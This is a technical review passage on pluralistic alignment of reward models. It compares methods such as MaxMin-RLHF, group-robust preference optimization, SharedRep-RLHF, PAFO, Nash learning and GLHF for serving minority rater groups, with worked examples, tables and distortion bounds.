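A language model told to answer as a member of the missing group may be a poor substitute for real annotators, especially when that group is a minority. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models on politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, and compared the predicted spread of ratings with the spread among real members of each group. Without any instructions about identity, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. Telling instruction-tuned models to judge as a member of a particular group tended to move their predictions closer to the real ratings of majority groups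 but further from those of minority groups. The effect was strongest for offensiveness, where a developer might most want the missing group's opinion.

Saakyan and colleagues had similar trouble predicting each quadrant's verdicts. On D3CODE, their models did not consistently beat a rule that labeled everything unsafe. A model trained on existing ratings was better at finding items on which cultures might disagree, so a developer could use one to choose which items to send to a wider range of people. But that training also requires ratings from those cultures.

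### The risks of recording who people are

Rare demographic profiles helped Orlikowski and colleagues' model recognise raters, and they could help an outsider identify them too. In their intimacy dataset of 261 raters, the most common combination of gender, age, race and education covers 16 people, and many combinations cover only one. Every extra trait makes the audit more detailed but also makes raters easier to identify.

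The law also restricts what developers can record. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, or religious or philosophical beliefs, as well as data about health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Age and gender are not on that list. Grouping people by values doesn't avoid the restriction, because a questionnaire about tradition and religion can reveal beliefs the law covers.

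Raters can consent to sharing their group membership when they sign up, but some will decline, which leaves gaps in the data. To use a group-aware model for an ordinary user, the developer would have to ask for the same information or infer it, and inferring someone's religion is sensitive too.

### Matching the split without recording the groups

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a method that needs only the share of annotators who chose each answer. It replaces the single reward model with a set of them, called an ensemble. Each function *r_j* in the set has a weight α_j, the weights add up to 1, and each function votes for whichever answer it scores higher, however small the lead. The predicted share of people who prefer answer *y* to *y′* is the total weight of the functions that vote for *y*:

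$$\hat p(x,y,y') = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\{r_j(x,y) > r_j(x,y')\}$$

The ensemble is pairwise calibrated with error ε if the squared difference between the weighted share of its functions that prefer an answer and the true share *p*\* is at most ε on average over pairs of answers. In the running example, 70% of the pool prefers the cautious answer, so an ensemble of ten equally weighted functions matches the pool exactly if seven prefer the cautious answer and three prefer the direct one.

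An ensemble with one function per annotator would always be perfectly calibrated, but it would be too large to use. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small one is enough for any population of annotators with fixed preferences. Pick *k* annotators at random and give each an equal vote. For a pair on which a share *p*\* of the population prefers *y*, the number of votes for *y* follows a binomial distribution, so the expected squared error is

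$$\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{k} \;\le\; \frac{1}{4k}$$

If the average error over all possible draws is at most 1/(4*k), at least one draw must have an error no larger than that. Achieving an error of ε therefore takes at most about 1/(4ε) functions, regardless of the number of people or prompts. For a typical gap of 0.10 between predicted and true shares, ε is 0.01 and 25 functions are enough, while a gap of 0.05 takes 100.

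The proof shows that a good small ensemble exists but doesn't show how to find it, because nobody observes an annotator's complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even when there is only one prompt and the exact share is known for every pair of answers.

They therefore train the functions one at a time. The first is trained on the observed shares, and each later function is trained on the ensemble's remaining error. After each addition, they readjust all the weights. In the running example, the first function ranks the cautious answer higher, so the ensemble predicts a share of 100%, which is 0.30 too high. The second function is trained to fit −0.30, but its output is a probability and cannot go below zero. The closest it can get is zero, which means ranking the direct answer higher. Readjusting the weights to 0.70 and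 0.30 then removes the error.

They tested this on four datasets, including MultiPref, with eight functions for each. They compared the ensembles with a hypothetical single reward model that always chooses the majority's answer. Ensembles of two to four functions had lower calibration error than this benchmark on held-out prompts in all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at around six functions.

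The benchmark is demanding because it is given the majority's choice on every test pair, but it is also easy to beat because it always predicts 0 or 1. On the running example its squared error is 0.09, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model that predicts 0.70 has no error. The experiment therefore shows that several fixed rankings can represent a disagreement that one ranking can't, but not that the ensemble predicts the shares better than a well-calibrated single model. In one of the datasets, the ten "annotators" were themselves reward models.

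The functions ranked answers differently, but a minority would not always notice the difference. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, the top-ranked answers from five functions were all neutral and differed mainly in tone, emphasis and length. All the candidate answers came from one language model, so there may not have been a more devout or more sceptical answer to choose.

### The same split, different losers

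Pairwise calibration matches how many people disagree but not who they are. Suppose there are two pools of 100 people, and everyone compares a cautious and a direct answer to the same ten questions. On each question, 30 people in each pool prefer the direct answer. In the first pool, it is the same 30 people every time. In the second, each person prefers the direct answer on three of the ten questions, and those three vary from person to person.

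| | First pool | Second pool |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the direct answer, on each question | 30% | 30% |
| If everyone always gets the cautious answer | 30 people are disappointed 10 times out of 10 | 100 people are disappointed 3 times out of 10 |
| If the system picks a function at random each time | 70 people get their preferred answer 70% of the time, and 30 people get it 30% of the time | Everyone gets it 58% of the time |

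The two pools have identical shares, so an ensemble that is perfectly calibrated for one is perfectly calibrated for the other. But only the first contains a group that loses consistently. For those 30 people, a prediction of 0.70 for the cautious answer is wrong by 0.70 on every question, and pairwise calibration can't detect this error.

The shares also don't determine which ensemble to build. One ensemble could have seven functions that always prefer the cautious answer and three that always prefer the direct one. Another could have ten functions that each prefer the direct answer on a different set of three questions, with three functions preferring it on each question. Both have zero error. If users can choose a function, the first ensemble gives everyone in the first pool what they want on all ten questions. With the second, someone who always wants direct answers can get them on only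 three. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the true mix of preferences can't be recovered from anonymous shares, and aim only to find an ensemble that fits the shares.

An ensemble can also leave out a small group. Omitting a group with share *w* changes the predicted shares by at most *w*, so it adds at most *w*² to the squared error of an otherwise perfect ensemble. An ensemble can therefore omit a tenth of the population and still meet a target of 0.01. If the developer could draw 25 annotators at random, as in the proof, they would have a 60% chance of drawing nobody from a 2% group.

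Another of their theorems lets the developer remove functions that disagree with the population unusually often, which reduces calibration by a limited amount. This is meant to exclude extreme views, but the test measures only disagreement with the population, so it can also exclude a minority whose views are uncommon but not extreme.

If the developer stored an anonymous number for each rater, it could tell the two pools apart by comparing choices made by the same person, as Shirali and colleagues do. Two choices by the same person always match in the first pool but match only 53% of the time in the second. But the number doesn't show what the 30 people have in common, so the developer still couldn't tell which new users resemble them.

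## Does training for the worst-served group work better?

Multicalibration asks for accurate predictions in every group on a list. A rival approach, worst-group training, looks only at the group with the highest loss and tries to bring that loss down. If *L_g*(*r*) is the average loss of reward model *r* on group *g*'s comparisons, the objective is

$$\min_{r}\; \max_{g}\; L_g(r)$$

Training for the worst-served group predates its use on preference data. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) applied the method to neural networks and warned that a low worst-group loss on the training data does not guarantee a low worst-group loss on new data.

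In the running example, a group-blind model must make the same prediction for groups A and B. At 0.50, the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.69 for both groups. A higher prediction raises the loss for B, and a lower one raises it for A, so worst-group training leads to a prediction of 0.50 however many raters each group has. Pooled training predicted 0.70, which ranked the pair wrongly for B. At 0.50, the two answers tie, which is better for B, but the model no longer ranks the pair correctly for A.

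### A reward model for each group

MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024 alongside their impossibility theorem, puts off the conflict until policy training. It fits a separate reward model *r_u* for each group *u*. If nobody recorded the groups, it finds them by expectation-maximisation, a standard way of sorting data into clusters:

1. Start with a chosen number of reward models.
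2. Assign each rater to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that rater's choices together.
3. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of the raters assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

The developer needs to know which comparisons came from the same person, but nothing else about them. Policy training then aims for

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

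At each step, the algorithm computes each group's average score under the current policy, then updates the policy to raise the lowest one.

Training for the worst-served group produces one policy for everyone, so it can't give groups A and B different answers. Suppose the reference policy gives the cautious and direct answers equally often, and we measure each group's scores relative to its average for the two. The cautious answer is then worth 0.69 to group A and −0.42 to group B. Both groups average zero under the reference policy, and any shift towards either answer pushes one of them below zero, so the best max-min policy is to keep giving each answer half the time.

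Max-min training does better when some answer suits both groups. In the simulation where the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, the MaxMin-RLHF policy wrote short, positive reviews.

Chakraborty and colleagues also ran a larger test with a 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu2-7B. GPT-4 played the raters, 40 in each of two groups with different instructions, and the clustering had sorted all of them correctly by the fourth round on each of three datasets. GPT-4 then compared each trained policy's answers to 50 prompts with those of the original model, judging by each group's preferences. The table gives the win rate for whichever group did worse:

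| | First dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| Single reward model, equal groups | 52.0% | 53.7% | 52.6% |
| Single reward model, groups at 10:1 | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF's reward models appear to have learned from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the second row is the fairer comparison. The worse-off group gained 0.8 to 5.5 points over that row, which is a small gain for a test of only 50 prompts.

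### Giving more weight to the group with the highest loss

A few months later, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, brought the same aim to direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model. (Their method shares the initials GRPO with group relative policy optimization, an unrelated and better-known algorithm.) It writes the group's name or number into the prompt and gives each group a weight α_g. Each step draws one comparison, computes its loss ℓ, and multiplies the weight of the group it came from:

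$$\alpha_g \leftarrow \alpha_g \exp\!\Big(\eta\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\Big)$$

Here η is a step size, *N* is the total number of comparisons and *N_g* is the number from the group. The factor *N*/*N_g* makes up for small groups coming up less often. The algorithm rescales the weights to add up to 1, then updates the policy on that comparison in proportion to the group's weight and *N*/*N_g*. Groups that have accumulated more loss therefore have more influence on the policy.

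Because the prompt names the group, the policy can learn to give A and B different answers, so it isn't forced into a tie. The weights mainly determine which group's errors training emphasizes most.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using the model Gemma-2B. They compared it with the same training without group weights. Over five runs, the weights lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-served country. But the training data used each country's most common answer as the preferred one and a random alternative as the rejected one, so the experiment didn't measure how the method affects minorities within a country.

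Ramesh and colleagues also simulated a simpler remedy, weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. This closed part of the gap when the groups differed only in size, but did nothing when they were equally large and one was harder to learn. They acknowledge that their own method has little advantage when groups are similar in both size and difficulty. They add that its objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and offer a variant that balances the worst group's loss against the average.

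### When the worst-served group is also small

When each group has its own reward model, that model has to learn the group's preferences from that group's comparisons alone. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as the minority's share fell, and the minority's results approached the majority's only when that share reached about 20%.

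Their remedy is to let the groups share what they have in common. They assume that a score is linear, meaning a weighted sum of *d* known features of the prompt and answer. MaxMin-RLHF learns all *d* weights separately for each group. SharedRep-RLHF instead writes group *u*'s weights as

$$\theta_u = B\,w_u$$

where the matrix *B* describes *K* traits that the whole pool helps to learn, and *w_u* holds just *K* numbers for how much the group cares about each trait. In the film-review test, *K* was 2. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, the bound on a group's error then shrinks with √*N*, for the whole dataset, instead of √*N_u*, for the group's own comparisons. For a group with 2% of the data, that would make the bound about seven times smaller.

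That claim is too strong. If a group supplied no comparisons, its *w_u* would be completely undetermined, but its bound would still shrink as other groups' data grew. The proof mistakenly applies one group's error to every group's comparisons. A safer conclusion is that sharing reduces how many numbers the model must learn from a group's own data, from *d* to *K*.

The experiments tested the method on three tasks with simulated groups. For film reviews, the majority now wanted short reviews and the minority wanted short, positive ones. For school mathematics problems, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred brief ones and the minority wanted every step explained. In the dialogue task, the majority valued harmlessness and helpfulness, while the minority valued only helpfulness. The win rate is the share of cases in which the method gave the minority a higher true score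 than a max-min policy trained on the true scores did.

| Task | Minority share | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% |
| Film reviews | 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% |
| Mathematics | 5% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| Mathematics | 20% | 31.7% | 22.8% |
| Dialogue | 1% | 33% | 34% |
| Dialogue | 10% | 30% | 32% |

The largest gain, 20 points, came on mathematics with a 5% minority. Part of that gain reflects an unusually bad result for MaxMin-RLHF, which scored 19.9% even with a minority of only 1%. The gain also came with a drop in the majority's win rate, from 30.4% to 9.5%. With minorities of 15% and 20%, MaxMin-RLHF worked better for the mathematics minority.

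Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, aim instead for a Pareto improvement, in which at least one group gains and no group loses. They first train a reward model on everyone, and it mostly learns the majority's preferences. They then train a separate copy, or specialist, further on each minority group's comparisons. Finally, they combine the specialists into one model, which learns partly from each rater's choice and partly from the probability given by the specialist for that rater's group. The combined model receives a user number and some of the user's past interactions, but no group label, so the developer needs the groups only during training.

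They tested it on two datasets. In Personal-LLM, the minority is the 15% of users whose preferences have the least support among other users. In DSP, the researchers assigned each user one of five preference types, three of which had 5% of users each. The table shows pair accuracy:

| | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
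| With user information | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| The same, with extra weight on the minority | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |

Most of the improvement over pooled training came from knowing the user. Not every method could use that knowledge, and two others that learn about each user scored only 50.3% and 34.0% for the Personal-LLM minority. PAFO itself added just under five points on each dataset. Its lead over simple reweighting is small on Personal-LLM. The percentages fit a test set of 300 minority comparisons, which would mean PAFO ranked 225 correctly and reweighting 220. The DSP result is more persuasive, because reweighting lowered the majority's score by two points while PAFO left it unchanged. Still, the combined model recovered only about a third of the specialist's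 advantage for the minority.

### Matching each group's own best model

The specialist's 86.7% suggests another standard. Instead of asking which group has the highest error, we can ask how much worse each group does than it would with a model chosen for it alone. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, turned this into a formal goal, now known as multi-group learning. Given a set *H* of benchmark models and a collection *G* of groups that may overlap, the learner must find one model *f* such that

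$$L(f\mid g)\;\le\;\min_{h\in H} L(h\mid g)+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } g\in G$$

The best benchmark model can differ from group to group, so *f* often has to lie outside *H*. An algorithm from Tosh and Hsu builds *f* much as patching builds a multicalibrated model. It searches for a group and a benchmark model that beats the current model on that group, uses that benchmark model for everyone in the group, and searches again. As with patching, a change can hurt an overlapping group, but each change lowers the loss over the whole pool, so the process has to stop.

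Multi-group learning needs less data than multicalibration. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, proves that the number of comparisons needed grows as ε⁻² instead of ε⁻³, where ε is the excess error allowed within a group multiplied by the group's share of the data. Keeping the excess error within a 2% group to 0.05 requires an ε of 0.001, so the data requirement scales with a factor of a million instead of a billion. If each comparison belongs to only a few groups and the developer can list them, another of Okoroafor's algorithms reduces the factor to 20,000. These figures leave out constants and a multiplier for the complexity of the benchmark models and groups.

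To compare the three promises, suppose a developer has three reward models and three groups of raters. A model's error rate for a group is the share of the group's comparisons in which the model scores the rejected answer higher, with ties counting as half. Raters in group R rush, so even the best model for them has an error rate of 45%.

| | Error for P | Error for Q | Error for R | Largest excess over own best | Largest calibration error |
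|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's own best model | 20% | 30% | 45% | 0 | |
| First model | 43% | 44% | 45% | 23 points | 0.10 |
| Second model | 21% | 31% | 47% | 2 points | 0.06 |
| Third model, always predicts 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30 points | 0 |

Worst-group training chooses the first model, because its highest error is 45% and the second model's is 47%. Compared with the second model, the first lowers group R's error by two points but raises group P's by 22 and group Q's by 13. The objective also gives no reason to improve the first model for P and Q, because cutting their errors to 20% and 30% without changing R's would leave the worst error at 45%.

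Only the second model meets the multi-group learning criterion with a tolerance of two points. The third model can't rank anything, yet it is the only one that is multicalibrated for these rater groups with a tolerance of 0.05. Adding context groups would reveal the third model's failure, as it did when the answers came in random order, and patching could bring the second model's probabilities within the 0.05 tolerance.

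One model can provide the last two guarantees. Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that a model meeting their panprediction guarantee becomes a multi-group learner if the developer rounds each prediction to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.50. Neither guarantee implies a low error for a group whose own best model has a high error. For group R, no model can get below 45% error unless the developer collects more carefully made choices.

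### A group that chooses at random

In the table, carelessness in group R determined which model everyone got. The effect can be more extreme. Suppose 90% of one group prefer the cautious answer, a second group chooses by coin toss, and the reward model is group-blind. At a prediction of 0.50, both groups have a loss of 0.69. Any other prediction raises the loss for the coin-tossers, so worst-group training predicts 0.50 and ranks neither answer first. This happens even if the coin-tossers are 1% of the pool, and they gain nothing from it because they have no preference to satisfy.

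Telling the model which group an annotator belongs to removes the forced tie, but training still gives more weight to the group with noisier labels. Even with the best possible predictions, the average loss is 0.33 for the first group and 0.69 for the coin-tossers. Under the update rule of Ramesh and colleagues, with a step size of 0.01, the coin-tossers' weight would be about 40 times the other group's after 1,000 further steps, so training would focus almost entirely on a group whose loss can't fall.

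Mukherjee and colleagues describe something similar for policies. Their Lemma 4.1 states that the group with the lowest score under max-min training is the one whose ideal policy spreads probability most evenly over answers. Weak or inconsistent choices produce such a policy. The lemma can't hold for arbitrary scores, because adding a constant to one group's scores can change which group is lowest without changing any group's ideal policy. But when the scores share a baseline, a group with noisy choices has small score differences and so has little to gain from any policy.

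Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose subtracting the part of each group's loss that no available model can remove. They illustrate this with one group whose outcome is always 0.1 and another whose outcome is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The learner must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for both:

| Prediction | Squared error, first group | Squared error, noisy group | Largest error | Largest excess |
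|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Worst-group training gives 0.6, which lowers the noisy group's loss by 0.03 and raises the other group's by 0.21. Minimising the largest excess loss gives 0.3. In the coin-tossing example, the same correction moves the prediction from 0.50 to about 0.72, which ranks the cautious answer first.

Agarwal and Zhang also give a case where the correction makes things worse. Three models have losses of 0, 0.50 and just over 0.50 for one group, and 1, 0.90 and 0.40 for another. Minimising the largest excess loss picks the second model. Worst-group training picks the third, which is far better for the second group and almost as good for the first. The correction depends on knowing each group's lowest achievable loss. The algorithm in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*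 (2023) estimates this by training a separate model for each group alongside the main one. Training these separate models is hardest for the small groups the method is meant to help.

The amount of noise in real preference data is uncertain. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), error-detecting software flagged 39% of the samples in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset as possibly mislabelled. Some of those labels may be sincere choices by people with unusual preferences. Ambiguous prompts also produce more disagreement, according to the paper, so a group could have the highest loss merely because its members judged more ambiguous prompts.

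### The case for worst-group training

Defenders of worst-group training can reply that the comparison above assumes too much, because a group-blind model often can't meet the guarantees of multi-group learning or multicalibration when groups disagree. Worst-group training always has a solution. It also provides a rule for choosing one answer for everyone, which two accurate predictions don't. Chakraborty and colleagues take that rule from the egalitarian principle in social choice theory, that society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. Someone who accepts this principle may consider a coin toss between A and B fairer than always giving B the answer most of its members reject.

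The method is also easy to add to existing training code. Ramesh and colleagues multiply each comparison's loss by a group weight, while MaxMin-RLHF switches between reward models from one training step to the next. Multicalibrated probabilities, by contrast, may not fit any set of scores.

Worst-group training also changes the ranking, which rescaling the scores can't do. A context-group audit could pass a model that ranked every pair against B's wishes. But a method that trains on the worst group's loss, or on that group's scores for the policy's answers, has to adjust when the group gets answers it dislikes.

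The approach works with very few groups, two in MaxMin-RLHF's experiments and five in Ramesh and colleagues', and the developer needs only an average loss or score for each group rather than a check at every level of prediction. But the more small groups the developer adds, the more likely it is that the group with the highest measured loss had an unlucky sample or made careless choices. Worst-group training is therefore most defensible for a few large groups that have similar levels of noise and must all receive the same answer. When the system knows enough about its users to answer them differently, A can have the cautious answer and B the direct one, so each group's own best model is the better target.

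## If the reward model is right for every group, will the trained AI serve every group?

Even if patching makes the reward model predict exactly how often each rater group would choose one answer over another, an AI system trained against it can still serve some groups badly. Comparisons record which answer people choose but not how much the choice matters to them, so correct predictions don't determine which answer is best when everyone receives the same one. Training also moves the system towards answers with unusually high scores, and raters may have judged very few of those.

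### Accurate scores that favour different answers

Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups of people who read summaries. The table shows each group's true scores and how often each summary length would win a comparison with one of the other two if a random reader chose.

| | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that loves long summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group that loves short summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
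| Group that slightly prefers medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average score | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Win rate | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The same reward predictions can lead to different summaries, depending on the rule for using them. Giving everyone a long summary, or everyone a short one, produces the highest average score. Pooled training is based on win rates, so it favours medium summaries, which nobody likes much. A rule that protects the group with the lowest score also picks medium summaries.

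Shirali and colleagues found a similar case in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The third of the four answers had the highest win rate, although no political group ranked it first.

Multicalibration does not determine which of these rules to use. Its omniprediction guarantee covers losses that depend on which answer a rater chose, not on how strongly the rater felt. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats several possible goals, including high average benefit, limited harm and resistance to dishonest raters, as different objectives over the same set of achievable outcomes, and the developer still has to pick one.

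### What the choices leave out

The developer could calculate the average score in that example because everyone within a group had the same tastes. When tastes vary within a group, its choices may not reveal even the average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much users can lose as a result. They give each user a utility *u* between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assume that the user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with β*u* as the score. A higher β means that people more reliably choose the answer that benefits them more. The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns, in the worst case over all populations of users. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users could have received twice the average utility.

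Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose β is 5 and there are many possible answers. For 20% of users, one special answer has a utility of 1 and every other answer has a utility of 0. For the other 80%, the special answer has a utility of 0 and the rest have a utility of about 0.1. When a comparison includes the special answer, the minority chooses it 99% of the time and the majority 38% of the time, for an overall rate of 50%. Comparisons between the other answers also split evenly. A reward model that predicts 0.50 for every pair is therefore exactly right about this population, but it gives no information about which answer is special, even though that answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08.

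Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}$$

when there are many possible answers. The limit holds however many users take part.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Best possible distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.02 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
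| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 |

The problem gets worse when people choose more reliably, because someone who nearly always chooses what they prefer makes the same choices whether they care slightly or a great deal. Asking each user for several comparisons could help in principle, but the limit still applies to any method that gives little probability to an answer that loses to every other answer, and most familiar methods do this.

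### Nash learning and standard training

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, achieves the best possible distortion. It estimates how often each answer beats each other answer, rather than fitting scores, and then looks for a policy that no permitted rival would beat more than half the time. When three raters' preferences form a cycle, for instance, it gives each of the three answers a third of the time.

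The proof that Nash learning is optimal is short. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is *L* = 1/4, and its average slope between 0 and β is (σ(β) − ½)/β. If ℓ stands for that average slope, then for any two utilities *u* and *v*

$$\sigma\big(\beta(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\,(L\,u-\ell\,v)$$

Let *u* be a user's utility from the Nash policy's answer, and *v* the same user's utility from the answer of the permitted policy with the highest average utility across users. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any permitted policy, so the left side is at least zero on average. The highest average utility is therefore at most *L*/ℓ = *D* times the Nash policy's.

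Standard training with a single reward model and direct preference optimization can both do much worse, as an example adapted from Gölz and colleagues shows. Suppose β is 5 and there are three answers. For 97% of users, X has a utility of 0.2, Y has 0 and Z has 1. For the other 3%, Y has a utility of 1 and the rest have 0. Z appears in the comparisons 200 times as often as X or Y, so almost all the developer's information about X and Y comes from comparisons with Z. Y wins 3.6% of those comparisons, mostly because of the 3% who strongly prefer it, while X wins 3.2%. Pooled training therefore scores Y above X.

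This matters only if the policy can't give everyone Z, which happens when the reference policy almost never produces Z and the new policy can't move far from it. The choice is then between X and Y, and standard training picks Y, which has an average utility of 0.03, compared with 0.19 for X. Nash learning uses the few direct comparisons of X with Y, in which X wins 71% of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss from standard training can grow exponentially with β.

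*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) makes this less alarming by showing that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the reference policy gives. Without a mismatch, standard training with scores clipped to a fixed range has the best possible distortion up to a constant factor. A developer who collects comparisons on the reference policy's own answers therefore has little reason to switch to Nash learning on these grounds. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) also objects that Nash learning optimizes against the worst possible opponent, which may be too pessimistic a goal for a language model.

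All these guarantees are about the average over everyone. In the running example, the cautious answer wins 70% of comparisons, so Nash learning trains the AI to give it as often as the limit on the policy allows. Group B therefore gets the same answer as group A.

### One policy with a guarantee for every group

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the optimal guarantee to every group on a list. Its algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), learns a single policy that receives each user's group memberships and can adapt its answers to them.

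If no groups overlapped, the developer could run Nash learning on each one. But a 70-year-old woman in Kenya belongs to at least three groups and can receive only one answer. Treating every combination of *K* groups as a separate population would create up to 2ᴷ learning problems, most with very little data.

The theorem concerns one prompt with *m* fixed answers. *T* users, drawn at random, each make one comparison. For any user, the policy is a lottery, meaning a probability for each answer, and every lottery must stay within a Kullback–Leibler divergence κ of the reference policy. Brodkey and colleagues define the policy's exploitability in group *k* as the largest margin by which a single permitted lottery, offered to the whole group, would beat it. The margin is the chance of winning a comparison minus the chance of losing it. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every group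 satisfies

$$\mathrm{Expl}_k \;\le\; 8\sqrt{\frac{R\,H}{T\,p_k}}+\frac{8\,R\,H}{T\,p_k}$$

Here *p_k* is the group's share of users, so *T p_k* is the expected number of comparisons from the group. *H* is the sum of κ, log(2*K*/δ) and a term that grows with log *K* and, extremely slowly, with *T*. *R* is *m* − 1 if, in each comparison, the algorithm draws one answer from its current policy and the other at random from the rest. If it draws both at random, *R* is *m*(*m* − 1)/2.

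As with multicalibration, the number of comparisons needed grows slowly as groups are added but quickly as the smallest group shrinks. With four answers, six groups, κ = 0.5 and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 196,000 comparisons from each group to guarantee a margin of at most 0.10, so that no rival lottery wins by more than 55% to 45%. If the smallest group has 2% of users, the total is about 9.8 million. Raising the number of groups from six to 87,440 only triples the requirement.

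The step from margins to benefit uses the same inequality as the proof for Nash learning. If *W_k* is the average utility of group *k* under the policy, and *W_k*\* is what the group would get from the single permitted lottery that suits it best, then

$$W_k \;\ge\; \frac{W_k^*}{D}-\frac{2\,\varepsilon_k}{\beta}$$

where ε_*k* is the bound on exploitability. With enough data, every group's distortion is therefore at most *D*, the same factor that Nash learning guarantees only for the population as a whole.

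GLHF keeps a specialist for each group, consisting of a lottery and a weight. When a user arrives, the policy mixes the lotteries of that user's groups, giving more influence to those with higher weights. The user chooses between two answers, and the algorithm then makes two updates to the specialist of every group the user belongs to:

- The inner update shifts the specialist's lottery towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, then pulls it back if it has moved too far from the reference policy.
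- The outer update raises the specialist's weight if its lottery favoured the chosen answer over the rejected one more than the mixture did, and lowers the weight if it favoured it less.

The inner update makes the specialist do at least nearly as well within its group as any fixed lottery, and the outer update does the same for the mixture relative to the specialist. Step sizes shrink as a group accumulates data, so the algorithm doesn't need the group sizes as input. The final policy averages the policies from every round.

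No algorithm can improve on *D* if users' tastes are unrelated to their group. Suppose the 20% of users who love the special answer are spread evenly over all the groups. Every comparison is then also a coin toss within each group, so no algorithm can tell which answer is special. Varying the answers by group doesn't help, because every group has the same mix of tastes.

The guarantee is much better when groups do reveal what their members want. Brodkey and colleagues measure disagreement within a group as the average utility its members would get if each received their own favourite answer, minus *W_k*\*. Apart from sampling error, the loss is at most *D* − 1 times this difference. Suppose β is 4, so that *D* is 2.07, and a group would average 0.80 with individual favourites and 0.75 with its best single lottery. The loss is then at most 0.054, and the distortion at most 1.08. If all members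 share a favourite that the limit κ permits, the distortion approaches 1.

### Coffee and the colour of the sky

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on a public dataset in which people rated four coffees. The 3,369 respondents formed six overlapping groups, one containing everyone and the others defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The algorithms received one comparison per person, simulated from the ratings, and the researchers used other people's ratings to measure how well each policy served each group.

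In a parallel study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue while playing sixteen personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred style. The table gives the distortion for whichever group did worst.

| | Coffee | Sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| The same algorithm with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
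| No training, all answers equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

With Nash learning, the worst-served group of coffee drinkers could have got 28% more benefit from its own best lottery, compared with 8% with GLHF. Most of GLHF's improvement came from knowing the groups, since the same algorithm without that information did little better than Nash learning. On coffee, the pooled methods served their worst-off group less well than no training at all. They raised the average benefit across all drinkers but lowered it for several groups. In the sky study, the untrained policy did badly partly because two of the six answers were false.

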